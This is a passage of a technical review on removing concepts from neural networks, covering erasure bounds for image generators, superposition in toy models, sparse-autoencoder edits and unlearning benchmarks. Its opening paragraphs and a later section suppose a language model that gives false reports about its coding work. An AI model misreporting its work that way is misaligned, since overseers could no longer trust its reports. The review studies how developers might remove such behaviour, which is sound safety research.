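This limit applies to the total information, but the same reasoning shows that Z can hold at most H(B|A) bits about a particular second concept B. If A and B are independent, this forces no loss of information about B. If both are evenly split yes-or-no concepts that agree in 90% of examples, Z can keep at most 0.47 of the one bit that describes B. At 99% agreement, it can keep at most 0.08. Perfectly removing A must damage B in these cases because B is evidence about A.

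A developer who wants a model to stop deceiving people rarely needs to remove all information about deception. Suppose false reports occur mostly in coding answers. Removing all that information would then require partly hiding whether an answer is about code, because knowing this helps predict deception. The developer only needs the model to report its work honestly, even if an observer could still guess where deception would have occurred.

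### A lower bound on damage in image generators

A bound in *You Can't Have It Both Ways* applies to what a model produces and not to what a classifier can read. It concerns image generators that turn random noise into a picture step by step, guided by a prompt. At one chosen layer and step, each prompt has an average activation. A concept's region consists of the activations of all prompts that produce the concept, plus everything within a small radius ρ of them. The bound is

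γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L

with these symbols:

- κ is the share of the target region's volume that also lies in the region of at least one other concept.
- ε is the highest probability, over all prompts, that the edited model still produces the target.
- γ is the damage, a ceiling on how far the edit moves the activations of prompts for other concepts, on average.
- L is the largest change in the probability of producing a concept per unit of movement in the activations.

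Suppose the developer wants to erase horses. The proof assumes that every prompt in the horse region originally produces a horse with probability 1. After the edit, that probability is at most ε, so it has fallen by at least 1 − ε. Since the probability can change by at most L per unit of movement in the activation, the activation must have moved by at least (1 − ε)/L. According to the proof, prompts for other concepts land in the shared part of the horse region with probability at least κ, and their activations must move just as far. Multiplying κ by (1 − ε)/L gives the bound.

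The paper estimates L at 0.174. If 5% of horses still get through, the activations of horse prompts would have to move by about 5.5 units. The estimated κ for horses is 0.81, so the average movement for other concepts would be at least 4.4 units. For castles, with a κ of 0.27, it would be at least 1.5 units. If ε and γ are both zero, the bound fails for any κ above zero, so the paper calls it impossible to achieve perfect erasure and perfect preservation at once.

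### Weak points in the proof

The step from volume to probability doesn't hold in general. κ is a share of the target's volume, but the average damage depends on how often prompts for other concepts land in the shared part. The paper explicitly assumes this link and says that it holds when each concept's activations are spread roughly evenly over its region, but it can fail even then. If the horse region has a volume of 1, another concept's region has a volume of 10, and the two overlap in a volume of 0.8, then κ is 0.8, but evenly spread prompts for the other concept land in the shared part only 8% of the time.

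Averaging over all other concepts makes the problem worse. The main experiments use a vocabulary of 65 concepts, in which horse has seven close neighbors. If only prompts for those seven can reach the shared part, the probability of landing there is at most 7 in 64, or 11%, but the proof requires 81%. Restricting the theorem to neighbors would avoid this difficulty but not the one about unequal volumes.

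The proof also assumes that prompts with similar activations move together when it extends the minimum movement from horse prompts to nearby prompts "by continuity of the displacement field". This is plausible for an edit that acts directly on the activations at the chosen layer, because such an edit can't treat two identical activations differently. But an edit to the weights changes how the network computes an activation from a prompt, so it might move the activation for "horse" and leave the one for "donkey" in place, even if both started at the same point. The paper acknowledges that activations at one layer don't determine the picture.

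A weaker version of this step does follow from the assumption about L. If a prompt's activation starts within ρ of the activation of a prompt that always produces horses, it produces a horse with probability at least 1 − Lρ. Erasure has to reduce this probability to ε, so the activation has to move by at least (1 − ε)/L − ρ. When ρ is small, this bound requires meaningful movement, but it applies to prompts that already produce horses much of the time. It doesn't require the activation to move at all for a prompt that reliably produces a donkey and no horse.

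Even a sound version of the bound would apply to how far activations move, not to how much the pictures degrade. L limits how much the pictures can change for a given movement but sets no minimum, so an activation could move a long way without making the donkey pictures any worse. The theorem is therefore more useful for predicting that damage increases with κ, which can be tested, than for proving that the damage is unavoidable.

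### Tests on thirteen erasure methods

The paper estimated κ from 50 prompts per concept by counting how many of the target's activations had a neighbor's activation within the typical distance between two target activations. The researchers then used 13 methods to erase five concepts from the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.4. They scored erasure by how often a classifier failed to find the target in pictures whose prompts named it. They scored neighbor preservation by how often the classifier recognized related concepts, relative to the original model.

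No method averaged above both 90% erasure and 80% neighbor preservation across the five concepts. TRUST, which adjusts only the neurons most closely tied to the target, came nearest, with 94% erasure and 76% preservation. UCE, which edits weights with a formula, preserved 89% of neighbors but erased only 81% of targets. STEREO, which searches for inputs that bring the target back and then suppresses those too, erased 99.8% of targets but preserved only 18% of neighbors.

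The damage also increased with estimated overlap. The table shows how well STEREO and AdvUnlearn preserved neighboring concepts. AdvUnlearn trains the model against prompts designed to recover the target. STEREO erased at least 93% of every target, and AdvUnlearn erased at least 96%.

| Target | Estimated κ | Preserved by STEREO | Preserved by AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 32% | 83% |
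| Cat | 0.77 | 28% | 72% |
| Horse | 0.81 | 15% | 71% |
| Bear | 0.82 | 14% | 67% |
| Dog | 0.89 | 2% | 63% |

Erasure is nearly constant within each column, so the comparison comes close to measuring difficulty as damage at a fixed strength of removal. AdvUnlearn also leaked more for dog than for castle. Prompts that only hinted at a dog still produced one 20% of the time, compared with 1% for castle. But the choice of method mattered more than the choice of target. AdvUnlearn preserved 61 percentage points more of dog's neighbors than STEREO did, while the difference in preservation between castle and dog under AdvUnlearn was only 20 points.

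Averages also hide some successes. SEOT, which alters the prompt's numerical representation while the model runs, erased 98% of castles and preserved 98% of their neighbors. AdvUnlearn also passed both thresholds for castles. The researchers tried four methods on five further targets, and one of these methods, ESD, which trains the model to steer away from the target's name, passed both thresholds for snakes. Snake's κ was 0.37. In the results reported by target, no method passed both thresholds when κ was 0.52 or higher.

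The additional targets follow the trend less closely. Average preservation fell only from 65% for snakes to 59% for cars, whose κ was 0.83. Across all ten targets, the rank correlation between κ and preservation under STEREO is about −0.8, compared with −1 for the original five. Erasure also varied widely under some methods. ESD preserved about 80% of the neighbors of both snakes and trees, but it erased 98% of the snakes and only 40% of the trees, whose κ was 0.63, so trees were much harder to remove at similar damage to neighbors. Dogs fit this pattern less well, because ESD erased 75% of them while preserving 94% of their neighbors.

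Some of the measured damage may simply be what removing the concept requires. The neighbors of dog were puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever, which are all dogs, so a model that can no longer draw any dog can't draw them either. The classifier gives each picture a single label, which makes "dog" and "labrador" separate categories and the missing labradors collateral damage. Castle's neighbors included palaces and cathedrals, which a developer could reasonably want to keep. The difference between 32% for castle and 2% for dog therefore reflects both overlap and the contradiction of removing dogs while keeping labradors. The success with snakes has the opposite flaw, because the neighbors were cobras, pythons and other snakes, and a model that preserved 81% of them had hardly stopped drawing snakes.

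The paper also tests the bound by measuring how far activations moved. Under STEREO, the average movement for neighbors ranged from 76 units for castle to 257 for dog, almost in proportion to κ. Solving the bound for L gave nearly the same value for all five targets, between 0.0032 and 0.0035, which the paper takes as a sign that STEREO operates near the limit. However, the theorem requires κ and movement to come from the same layer, and the researchers measured movement at a later layer than the one they used to estimate κ. At the later layer, the estimated κ was 0.39 for castle and 0.36 for cat, although cat's neighbors moved three times as far. With the later-layer estimates, the implied values of L no longer agree closely, ranging from about 0.0015 to 0.0050.

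Estimated overlap depends on the model and the step at which researchers measure it. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, castle's κ was 0.77 at an early step and 0.27 at the middle one, though the ranking of the targets changed little. In SDXL, a larger generator, castle's κ was 0.72. ESD's results on three targets in SDXL still followed the predicted order, with preservation falling as κ rose, from 91% for cat to 85% for castle and 77% for dog. In FLUX, the generator whose prompt encoder showed no measurable overlap, ESD still reduced neighbor preservation to between 36% and 41%, while unrelated concepts stayed above 95%. Measuring overlap only in the prompt encoder would not have predicted this damage.

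All ten targets were objects, and the paper lists artistic styles, personal identities and harmful content as untested. It suggests that a similar trade-off may arise in language models, but testing this would first require a reliable way to decide whether an output contains the target, which is much harder for deception than for an object such as a horse.

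## How small neural networks store features that occur together or exclude each other

How much a linear edit damages a second concept depends on the angle between the two concepts' directions, which is set during training. It is hard to study how co-occurrence in the data affects these angles in a large language model, because nobody has a complete list of the concepts inside one. Researchers have therefore built small networks whose inputs they control. In some of these networks, contrary to what a developer would expect from the labels, features that never occur together end up on the same line and features that always occur together end up at right angles.

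### Superposition in a toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks to copy a list of numbers through a layer too narrow to hold it. Each number stands for one feature, such as a floppy ear in a picture. It is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so a high S makes the inputs sparse. The network computes

h = Wx

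x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

where x is the list of features, h is the activation in the narrow layer and x′ is the copy. Column W_i of the weight matrix is the direction of feature i, b is a list of constants, and the ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on features that the researchers designate as important.

Multiplying this out gives the copy of a single feature:

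x′_i = ReLU(|W_i|² x_i + Σ (W_i · W_j) x_j + b_i)

The first term comes from the feature itself. The sum is called interference because every other feature leaks into the copy in proportion to the dot product of its direction and the original feature's direction. Features at right angles don't interfere, but a layer with m dimensions has room for only m directions that are all at right angles to one another.

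Without the ReLU, the best such network stores the m most important features and drops the rest. The ReLU lets it store more than m if the features are sparse enough. Elhage and colleagues tested this with five features and two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored two of them. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, and at 90% it stored all five. Superposition helps here because, when only one feature is active, the ReLU turns negative interference into zero. A slightly negative bias b also cancels small positive interference. Errors arise mainly when several features are active at once, which is rare in sparse data.

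The smallest example has two features, A and B, and one dimension. If A has a weight of +1 and B has a weight of −1, then h = x_A − x_B. When only A is active, at 0.8, h is 0.8 and the copies of A and B are 0.8 and 0. When only B is active, at 0.6, h is −0.6 and the copies are 0 and 0.6. But when both are active at those values, h is 0.2 and the copies are 0.2 and 0, so B is lost. The arrangement therefore suits features that rarely or never occur together.

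### Features that always or never occur together

Elhage and colleagues then varied how the features occurred together. In their correlated sets, the features were either all active or all inactive, but their values when active varied independently. In their anticorrelated sets, at most one feature was active at a time.

With two pairs of features in two dimensions, correlated partners ended up at right angles, and partners that were never active together pointed in opposite directions. With three correlated pairs in two dimensions, there was no room for right angles, and partners ended up side by side. When the researchers made the features active more often, the pairs began to merge. For a merged pair, the network kept only the combined direction (a + b)/√2 and lost the difference between the two features. No pair merged when each was active less than about 5% of the time, and all three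 merged at 25% to 50%.

A larger network stored two sets of ten correlated features in only ten dimensions. The features within each set were nearly at right angles, so almost all the interference was between features from different sets, which had no special tendency to occur together.

### Removing one of two opposite features

Suppose a network stores feature A along +e and feature B along −e, where e is a vector of length 1. A developer who removes A by projection replaces each activation h with h − (h · e)e. This sets both 0.8e, which represents A, and −0.6e, which represents B, to zero. The edit destroys both features, although no example contains both. LEACE would do the same, and SPLICE couldn't protect B, because the two directions lie on one line.

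An edit that acts only on the positive side avoids the damage:

h′ = h − max(0, h · e) e

This still turns 0.8e into zero but leaves −0.6e unchanged. A developer who saw a projection remove B might conclude that the model can't separate A from B, even though a different edit would have separated them perfectly.

When features A and B tend to occur together, the effect of removing A depends on how much room the network has. If A and B are at right angles, projecting out A leaves B intact. If three correlated pairs form a regular hexagon, projecting out one feature shortens its partner to 87% of its length but erases the feature on the opposite side, which belongs to another pair. If A and B have merged, no edit to the narrow layer can remove one and keep the other.

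Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, demonstrates a one-sided edit in a trained network. The network compressed 32 features into eight dimensions and kept 22 of them. Bal trained a sparse autoencoder with 128 units on the network's activations. Two pairs of features pointed in almost exactly opposite directions, and for each pair the autoencoder had one unit that fired for one feature and never for the other. In one of the pairs, switching the unit off changed its own feature's output 535 times as much as it changed the other features' outputs on average. Switching it off had no effect on inputs that contained only the opposite feature. The features occurred independently of one another, so having too few dimensions can produce opposite directions even for features that don't exclude each other.

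The same arrangement makes a stronger edit risky, because pushing A's unit below zero moves the activation toward −e, where the network stores B. Bal found that a unit that never fired for a feature could still switch that feature on when pushed the other way. A developer who suppresses one harm too strongly might therefore bring out a different behavior.

### Features of real text

Words in real text co-occur in more complicated ways than these artificial pairs. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network on Wikipedia articles. They took the 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out very common ones such as prepositions, and recorded which of them appeared in each block of 20 lines or paragraphs. This turned each block into a list of 10,000 ones and zeros, and they trained the network to reproduce these lists after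 passing them through a much narrower layer. They used about 1.6 million training samples.

Words that occurred together often pointed in similar directions. Sports terms formed one cluster and names another, and the months formed a circle in calendar order, with "Christmas" aligned with December. Much of the interference between words was useful, whereas Elhage and colleagues describe interference as noise that the ReLU has to filter out. If a block contains "December", interference from that word raises the output for "Christmas", which is often correct. When "Christmas" appeared alone in the input, its output reached only 0.2 instead of 1. In 81% of the test blocks that contained "Christmas", interference from the other words brought its output closer to 1. When the related words appeared without "Christmas", the negative constant and the ReLU limited false alarms.

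Prieto and colleagues did not remove any features, but the formula for x′ implies that removal would cause damage. Deleting December's contribution would weaken the network's output for "Christmas", and deleting the contributions of all the other words would bring that output back to 0.2. The damage would be greater for "Beatles", which the network could hardly reproduce without related words around it. This supports the claim that co-occurring behaviors are harder to remove, but the right angles found by Elhage and colleagues are evidence against it.

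The arrangement depends partly on the width of the narrow layer. In a test with 12 artificial features that co-occurred in a circular pattern, as months do, networks with fewer than six dimensions reproduced the circle. Networks with six to ten dimensions stored the features in opposite pairs, and with 12 dimensions every feature had a direction at right angles to the others. On the Wikipedia data, the clusters were distinct with 200 dimensions and weaker with 800.

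Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that developers commonly use when training language models, brought the clusters back at 800 dimensions. Storing each word separately and filtering out the interference requires a direction of length about 1 for every word, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of words. If the words share a few broad patterns, the squared weights only need to add up to the number of dimensions. For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, the total is roughly 10,000 with separate storage and 200 with shared patterns, so the penalty strongly favors sharing.

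Both arrangements can exist in one network. With 800 dimensions, a decoder without a ReLU could recover the 522 most frequent words reasonably well, which is possible when interference is mostly helpful. Recovering another 4,073 words required a ReLU's filtering. A small transformer, the type of network behind language models, also developed the clusters and the circle of months, although its task was to list the words that had already appeared rather than predict the next one. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) found that separately trained networks develop similar arrangements when their inputs are correlated in similar ways, which suggests that the arrangements are repeatable.

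The two studies are compatible. In the pairs that Elhage and colleagues used, the values of the two features vary independently, so a network that places the features close together loses information about each. In real text, a few broad patterns account for much of the variation, so a network can group related words around these patterns without losing much information.

### How correlation spoils the search for features

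Before removing a feature from a language model, a developer has to find it, often by using a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder reconstructs each of the model's activations by adding up its units' directions, each multiplied by that unit's value. Training minimizes the error in this reconstruction plus, in the standard version, a penalty on the units' total activity. Ideally, each unit corresponds to one feature.

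Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, showed that this fails when the autoencoder has fewer units than features and the features are correlated. A unit then mixes several features, which they call feature hedging. Their simplest test uses two features at right angles and an autoencoder with a single unit. Feature A is active in 25% of samples, and they varied how often feature B is active with and without A.

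| Relation | Chance of B when A is active | Chance of B when A is absent | What the unit learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | A only |
| B nested in A | 0.2 | 0 | A plus some of B |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | A plus some of B |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | A minus some of B |

The correlation in the third row is about 0.13, well below the 0.41 between the hate speech and discrimination labels in BeaverTails, so even a weak tendency to co-occur can contaminate a unit.

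The mixing happens because it reduces the rebuilding error. Chanin and colleagues also considered a nested pair in which A occurs alone in 30% of samples and together with B in 10%. Suppose the unit's direction tilts from A toward B by an angle φ. Without the activity penalty, the average squared error is

0.3 sin²φ + 0.1 (1 − sin 2φ)

The error is 0.10 with no tilt and falls to its minimum of 0.07 at a tilt of 17 degrees, because the tilted unit rebuilds the combination much better and A alone only slightly worse. A developer who then subtracts this unit from an activation containing both features also removes 36% of B. This loss comes entirely from the tool, since the network stores A and B at right angles.

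Hedging doesn't occur when the features are independent. With two units for two features, the autoencoder correctly recovered both the positively and the negatively correlated pairs. With one unit, making the penalty 100 times as strong removed the mixing for positively correlated features, because a unit that includes B fires more often and so incurs more of the penalty. A stronger penalty doesn't remove the mixing for negatively correlated features or for nested ones, where B never occurs without A.

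Adding a second unit for nested features creates a different problem, because the unit for the broad feature stops firing when the narrow feature is present. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption. If it happened with weapons and biological weapons, a developer who switched off the "weapons" unit would leave the biological weapons feature still active, and that feature would show up as leakage.

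How much an autoencoder mixes correlated features also depends on how many of its units can be active at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that, in a model with five features, an autoencoder limited to an average of 1.8 active units when the data needed 2.0 mixed features in proportion to their correlation, with no mixing at zero correlation. But correlation may not be the main source of error in more realistic data. On the larger artificial dataset of *SynthSAEBench* (2026), changing the strength of the correlations had a smaller effect than changing the amount of superposition.

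Chanin and colleagues tested for hedging in language models by adding 64 new units to trained autoencoders and continuing the training. If an old unit had mixed in part of a feature that now had its own unit, the old unit's direction should shift accordingly. They found such shifts, larger than chance would produce, in autoencoders of every size they tested on the small model Gemma 2 2B. The effect was largest in autoencoders with 4,096 units or fewer and was still present at 65,536.

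### Removing sparse autoencoder features from language models

These problems matter more because removal has had mixed results in practice so far. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge from two small Gemma models. They began with a unit that responds to text about evolution and natural selection. When they set it to zero, the model still answered a test question correctly with a probability above 99%. When they set it to about −20 wherever it would normally fire, the model chose a wrong answer with similar confidence, and its answers to unrelated questions did not get worse.

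Changing 10 or more units to cover more of the subject increased the side effects. The edited model forgot about as much as one treated with RMU, a fine-tuning method that disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text, but it lost more accuracy on unrelated subjects such as history and geography. Its predictions of ordinary web text seemed to worsen less. In one of the two models, pushing along random directions worked about as well as using the units' own directions, so the edit there may have disrupted the model's processing of biology questions without removing any specific knowledge. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) attributes the poor results to applying the same fixed edit in every context, and argues that a context-dependent edit can be effective.

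*Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (Hatua, Cano and Subudhi, 2026) tests whether a larger autoencoder helps. The researchers taught four small models facts about invented authors, then suppressed the units most specific to one author at a time. They measured selectivity, the rise in the model's error on the forgotten author divided by the rise on the others. A selectivity of 5 means the error on the other authors rose a fifth as much. They also took the 2,048 units most specific to the forgotten author and measured what share of the active ones responded to both that author and the others.

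| Model | Selectivity, 4K units | Selectivity, 64K units | Shared units, 4K | Shared units, 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.34 | 2.03 | 88.5% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.55 | 3.48 | 97.2% | 45.5% |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.08 | 5.52 | 89.9% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.08 | 6.06 | 90.9% | 73.9% |

Selectivity rose in the three models where the share of common units fell, and it fell slightly in the one where the share rose. This fits the idea that overlap causes collateral damage. Since the models and the facts stayed the same, some of the damage must have come from the autoencoder and not from overlap within the model. But the relationship is loose. In GPT-2 Large, selectivity rose from 1.10 to 4.32 between 8K and 16K units, while the share of common units fell only from 80% to 69%. In Llama, both measures rose between 4K and 16K. Selectivity is also a ratio, so it can be high even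 when the model forgot little. Hatua and colleagues did not compare the sizes at an equal level of forgetting.

Co-occurrence does not seem to be the main cause of side effects in every model. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, added the directions of 300 units, one at a time, in each of four language models and counted how many other units changed. Statistics collected beforehand, including how often units fired together and how crowded their directions were, helped to predict the side effects, but the best predictor was different in each model. For example, it was crowding in GPT-2 Small and the breadth of a unit's direct effect on the output in Pythia 70M.

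### What toy models can show about harm categories

Toy models can refute general claims. One network that stores disjoint features along the same line is enough to show that disjoint labels don't guarantee safe removal. Safe removal is also sometimes possible when features co-occur, as shown by a network that stores such features at right angles. Toy models also show which conditions matter, such as the width of the layer, the sparsity of the features and the use of weight decay.

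Experiments on small networks don't show which arrangement a particular language model has. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that the arrangement changes with the training objective and with how the features are distributed. Language models have thousands of dimensions per layer, but nobody knows how many features they store, so it is unclear whether they resemble the small networks with few dimensions relative to their features or those with more. Elhage and colleagues considered it very unclear how far their results apply to real networks, and suspected that some of the neat geometry was specific to their model.

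A harm category is also unlikely to be a single feature. Deception in a coding report presumably involves features for the test results, the user's expectations and the report's wording, and the model also uses some of these features in honest reports. The review describes concepts in language models that span several dimensions or lie along curves. A projection or one-sided edit along a single direction would not fully remove such concepts.

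Requests for weapons and requests for self-harm methods may rarely appear in the same message, but a chatbot may refuse both. Because each category then co-occurs with refusal, training could make their representations more similar even if no message ever contained both. Elhage and colleagues' toy experiments with disjoint features had no third feature that co-occurred with each of them, so the opposite directions they found are weak evidence about how a chatbot represents two harms it has learned to refuse.

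## Unlearning tests in which the material to forget overlaps with the material to keep

Researchers can choose which training data to remove from a real model and how much those data have in common with the data to keep, though they can't choose which features the model stores, as they can in a toy network. Several groups have run such tests on image classifiers and language models, and most found that unlearning is harder when the two sets overlap. But the overlapping data often differed in other ways too, such as how well the model had memorized them.

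### Removing one class from an image classifier

Unlearning is easiest in a classifier that sorts pictures into exclusive classes. In *Decoupling the Class Label and the Target Concept in Machine Unlearning*, Zhu, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a network on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures whose classes also form 20 broader groups. They tried to make the network forget "boy" and "girl", then compared the result with a network retrained without those pictures.

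Two simple methods came close to the retrained network. Gradient ascent on the pictures of boys and girls cut accuracy on them to 1.3%, and fine-tuning on all the other pictures cut it to 0.7%. The average gap from the retrained network over four measures was 3.0 percentage points for gradient ascent and 1.5 for fine-tuning. The measures were accuracy on forgotten, retained and new pictures, and how often an attacker judged that the forgotten pictures were not in the training data.

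They then changed the labels the network had learned, the concept it was supposed to forget, or both. In every case, the forget set contained only the pictures of boys and girls.

| Labels the network learned | Concept to forget | Gap, fine-tuning | Gap, gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 classes | Boys and girls | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 100 classes | All people | 28.5 | 8.9 |
| 20 groups | Boys and girls | 4.6 | 39.7 |
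| 20 groups | All people | 37.2 | 2.4 |

Fine-tuning did badly whenever the goal was to forget all people. The remaining pictures still included men, women and babies, so fine-tuning kept training the network to recognize people. This failure comes from an incomplete forget set and would occur regardless of how the network represented the pictures.

The last two rows are more informative about overlap because they use the same network and forget set and differ only in the goal. This network has a single label for people. A network retrained without boys and girls still labels 88% of them as people, because it has learned from the other people. Gradient ascent cut this figure to 7%, far lower than removing boys and girls requires. But when the goal was to forget all people, it helped that the method's effects spread beyond the forget set, and accuracy on people fell to 6%. Overlap inside the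 network made removal harder only when some of the overlapping material had to be kept.

### Zhao and colleagues' entanglement score

In 2024, Zhao and colleagues measured overlap inside image classifiers before unlearning, in what they describe as the first investigation of what makes unlearning hard. They took each picture's activations from the layer just before the output and calculated

ES = (V_R + V_S) / (½ (|μ_R − μ|² + |μ_S − μ|²))

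R is the retain set and S is the forget set. Their means are μ_R and μ_S, and μ is the mean of all the pictures. V_R and V_S are the average squared distances of the pictures in each set from that set's mean. The entanglement score ES is high when the pictures within each set are widely scattered but the two means are close together.

To get forget sets with different scores, the researchers ranked the training pictures by distance from the overall mean and took sets of 3,000 from different parts of the ranking. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the set farthest from the mean had a score of 310. Sets nearer the mean had scores of 1,077 and 1,612.

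They tested eight methods. NegGrad uses gradient ascent on the forget set, and NegGrad+ combines this with training on the retain set. Fine-tuning trains the network further on the retain set, and L1-sparse adds a penalty that pushes weights to zero. SCRUB trains a copy of the network to match the original on the retain set and differ from it on the forget set. Influence unlearning estimates what the weights would have been if the network had been trained without the forget set. Random-label trains the network on wrong labels for the pictures in the forget set, and SalUn does the same but changes only the weights most relevant to those pictures.

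The table gives their combined score, where 1 means a perfect match with a retrained network. The last column shows a separate forget set, which the researchers chose for low memorization.

| Method | ES 310 | ES 1,077 | ES 1,612 | Low memorization, ES 21,134 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| SCRUB | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
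| L1-sparse | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| NegGrad | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Influence unlearning | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| SalUn | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Random-label | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.71 |

Across the first three sets, every method did worse as entanglement rose. SCRUB lost 0.02, while Random-label lost 0.32. The researchers found the same trend on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a larger collection.

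But the original network's score also fell, from 0.94 to 0.76, although nobody had changed it. It correctly classified every picture to be forgotten in each set, while the retrained network's accuracy on those pictures dropped from 95% in the first set to 77% in the third. The third set therefore required more forgetting than the first.

Memorization can explain this difference. Zhao and colleagues define an example's memorization as the probability that a network classifies it correctly after training on it, minus that probability after training without it. Average memorization rose with entanglement, from 0.08 to 0.13 to 0.39. The last column of the table separates the two factors. The low-memorization set had an entanglement score 13 times that of the third set, yet every method scored higher on the low-memorization set. At least in these data, entanglement as this formula measures it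 mattered less than memorization.

Simple collateral damage also doesn't explain the results for the two relabeling methods. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a wrong label on a forgotten picture spreads to similar retained pictures and lowers accuracy on them. But SalUn's accuracy on retained pictures was 91% in the first set and almost 100% in the third. Its score fell because it forgot too much, with 41% accuracy on the forgotten pictures compared with 77% for the retrained network.

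### Damage to the nearest neighbors

A network can get much worse on a small part of the retain set while its score on the whole set barely changes. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, men, women and babies were three of the 98 remaining classes. A network that could no longer recognize any of them would lose only about three percentage points of accuracy across all retained pictures.

In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) looked for such damage by comparing unlearned and retrained networks example by example. They first removed the digit 9 from a classifier of handwritten digits. With both gradient ascent and random labels, the digits that the network represented as most similar to 9 lost the most accuracy.

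They also proved that gradient ascent has this effect in linear regression. Suppose the developer deletes one example with features x_f, on which the model's prediction error is r. With step size η, each step of gradient ascent adds 2ηr·x_f to the weights. This changes the prediction for another example x_q by 2ηr(x_q · x_f), so the prediction stays the same if x_q is orthogonal to x_f. Compared with retraining, the average increase in squared error is proportional to (x_q · x_f)², apart from a term that shrinks as the dataset grows. For feature vectors of equal length, an example with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the deleted one has about five times as much extra error as an example with a similarity of 0.4.

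To see whether averages hide this effect, Dolgova and Stich deleted half of the couch pictures from CIFAR-100. The retrained network recognized 47% of the deleted couches, because it had learned from the other half. The table shows how often each unlearned network still recognized the deleted couches, and how far its accuracy on retained pictures fell below the retrained network's.

| Method | Accuracy on deleted couches | Loss on all retained pictures | Loss on retained couches |
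|---|---|---|---|
| Influence unlearning | 71% | 0.3 points | 25.0 points |
| Gradient ascent | 69% | 1.3 points | 33.1 points |
| Random labels | 73% | 5.3 points | 11.4 points |
| Fine-tuning | 79% | 5.8 points | 4.5 points |

Influence unlearning did the least damage on average across all retained pictures, and fine-tuning did the most. But influence unlearning did far more damage than fine-tuning to the retained pictures of couches, although it also forgot somewhat more of what it was meant to forget. A developer who looked only at the average could choose a method that damages the retained material most closely related to what is being removed.

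Overlap doesn't have to cause this local damage. Dolgova and Stich trained a small network on the retained pictures most similar to the deleted ones and used its predictions as the new labels for the deleted couches. Accuracy on those couches fell to 53%, close to the retrained network's, while accuracy on the retained couches fell by only 2.2 points.

### Separate forget and retain sets in early language benchmarks

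Early tests of unlearning in language models were unlikely to show this kind of local damage. TOFU has the model forget some of 200 invented authors and remember the rest. WMDP tests whether a model has lost hazardous knowledge about subjects such as biological weapons, and uses mainly general exams to measure what it has kept. Who's Harry Potter removes knowledge of the Harry Potter books and checks the model's performance on unrelated tasks.

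The benchmarks did not completely separate the material to forget from the material to keep. In *ConceptGuard*, Kale and Harris (2026) note that WMDP's exams include some closely related subjects, and that a later benchmark, RWKU, tests knowledge near the facts to be forgotten. But they point out that none of these benchmarks pairs a harmful use of a concept with a legitimate use of the same concept.

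### Both kinds of question in one prompt

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built BLUR, a benchmark that combines material to forget with material to keep in several ways. In the simplest, a prompt contains one question about each. For example, one prompt has a question about what Harry Potter sees in the Mirror of Erised, followed by a question about the name of a kingdom in *His Dark Materials*, a different series. An ideal model would fail the first question and answer the second.

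The researchers tested gradient ascent, SCRUB and negative preference optimization (NPO), which treats the material to forget as rejected answers in preference training. They also tested gradient ascent and NPO with a penalty for changing the model's behavior on retained material. They measured what share of the original model's answer to the retained question reappeared, in the same order, in the unlearned model's answer. The table gives the results for plain gradient ascent.

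| Material to forget | Model | Retained question alone | With a forgotten question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | Llama 2 7B | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Hazardous knowledge (WMDP) | Zephyr 7B | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| 200 famous people (RWKU) | Llama 3 8B | 0.25 | 0.09 |

All five methods scored lower on the combined prompts in all three tests. However, Hu and colleagues don't report how the original models scored on those prompts, so some of the drop may come from the format. In one of their examples, the original model stated Euler's theorem in quite different words when the question came second, which would lower its score even without any unlearning. The same example shows real damage, because an unlearned model stated the theorem mostly correctly when asked for it alone but didn't state it at all after a question about a virus.

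Another BLUR test takes multiple-choice questions on general subjects, replaces a wrong answer with a term from the material to forget, and measures the change in accuracy. In an algebra question, for example, one wrong answer became "Mpro", the name of a viral enzyme. Accuracy fell from 61% to 50% in a model treated with RMU, the method that disrupts activations on hazardous text, but hardly changed under gradient ascent or SCRUB. With some unlearning methods, then, a single irrelevant term can interfere with retained knowledge.

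Overlap also affected how much forgotten knowledge returned after further training. After gradient ascent on Harry Potter, the model's answers to the forgotten questions scored 0.29. Hu and colleagues then fine-tuned it on harmless text that didn't contain the answers. Paragraphs about the character Harry raised the score to 0.49, text about wizards and magic in general raised it to 0.35, and meaningless Latin left it at 0.29. In the RWKU tests on famous people, the most closely related text didn't always restore the most knowledge.

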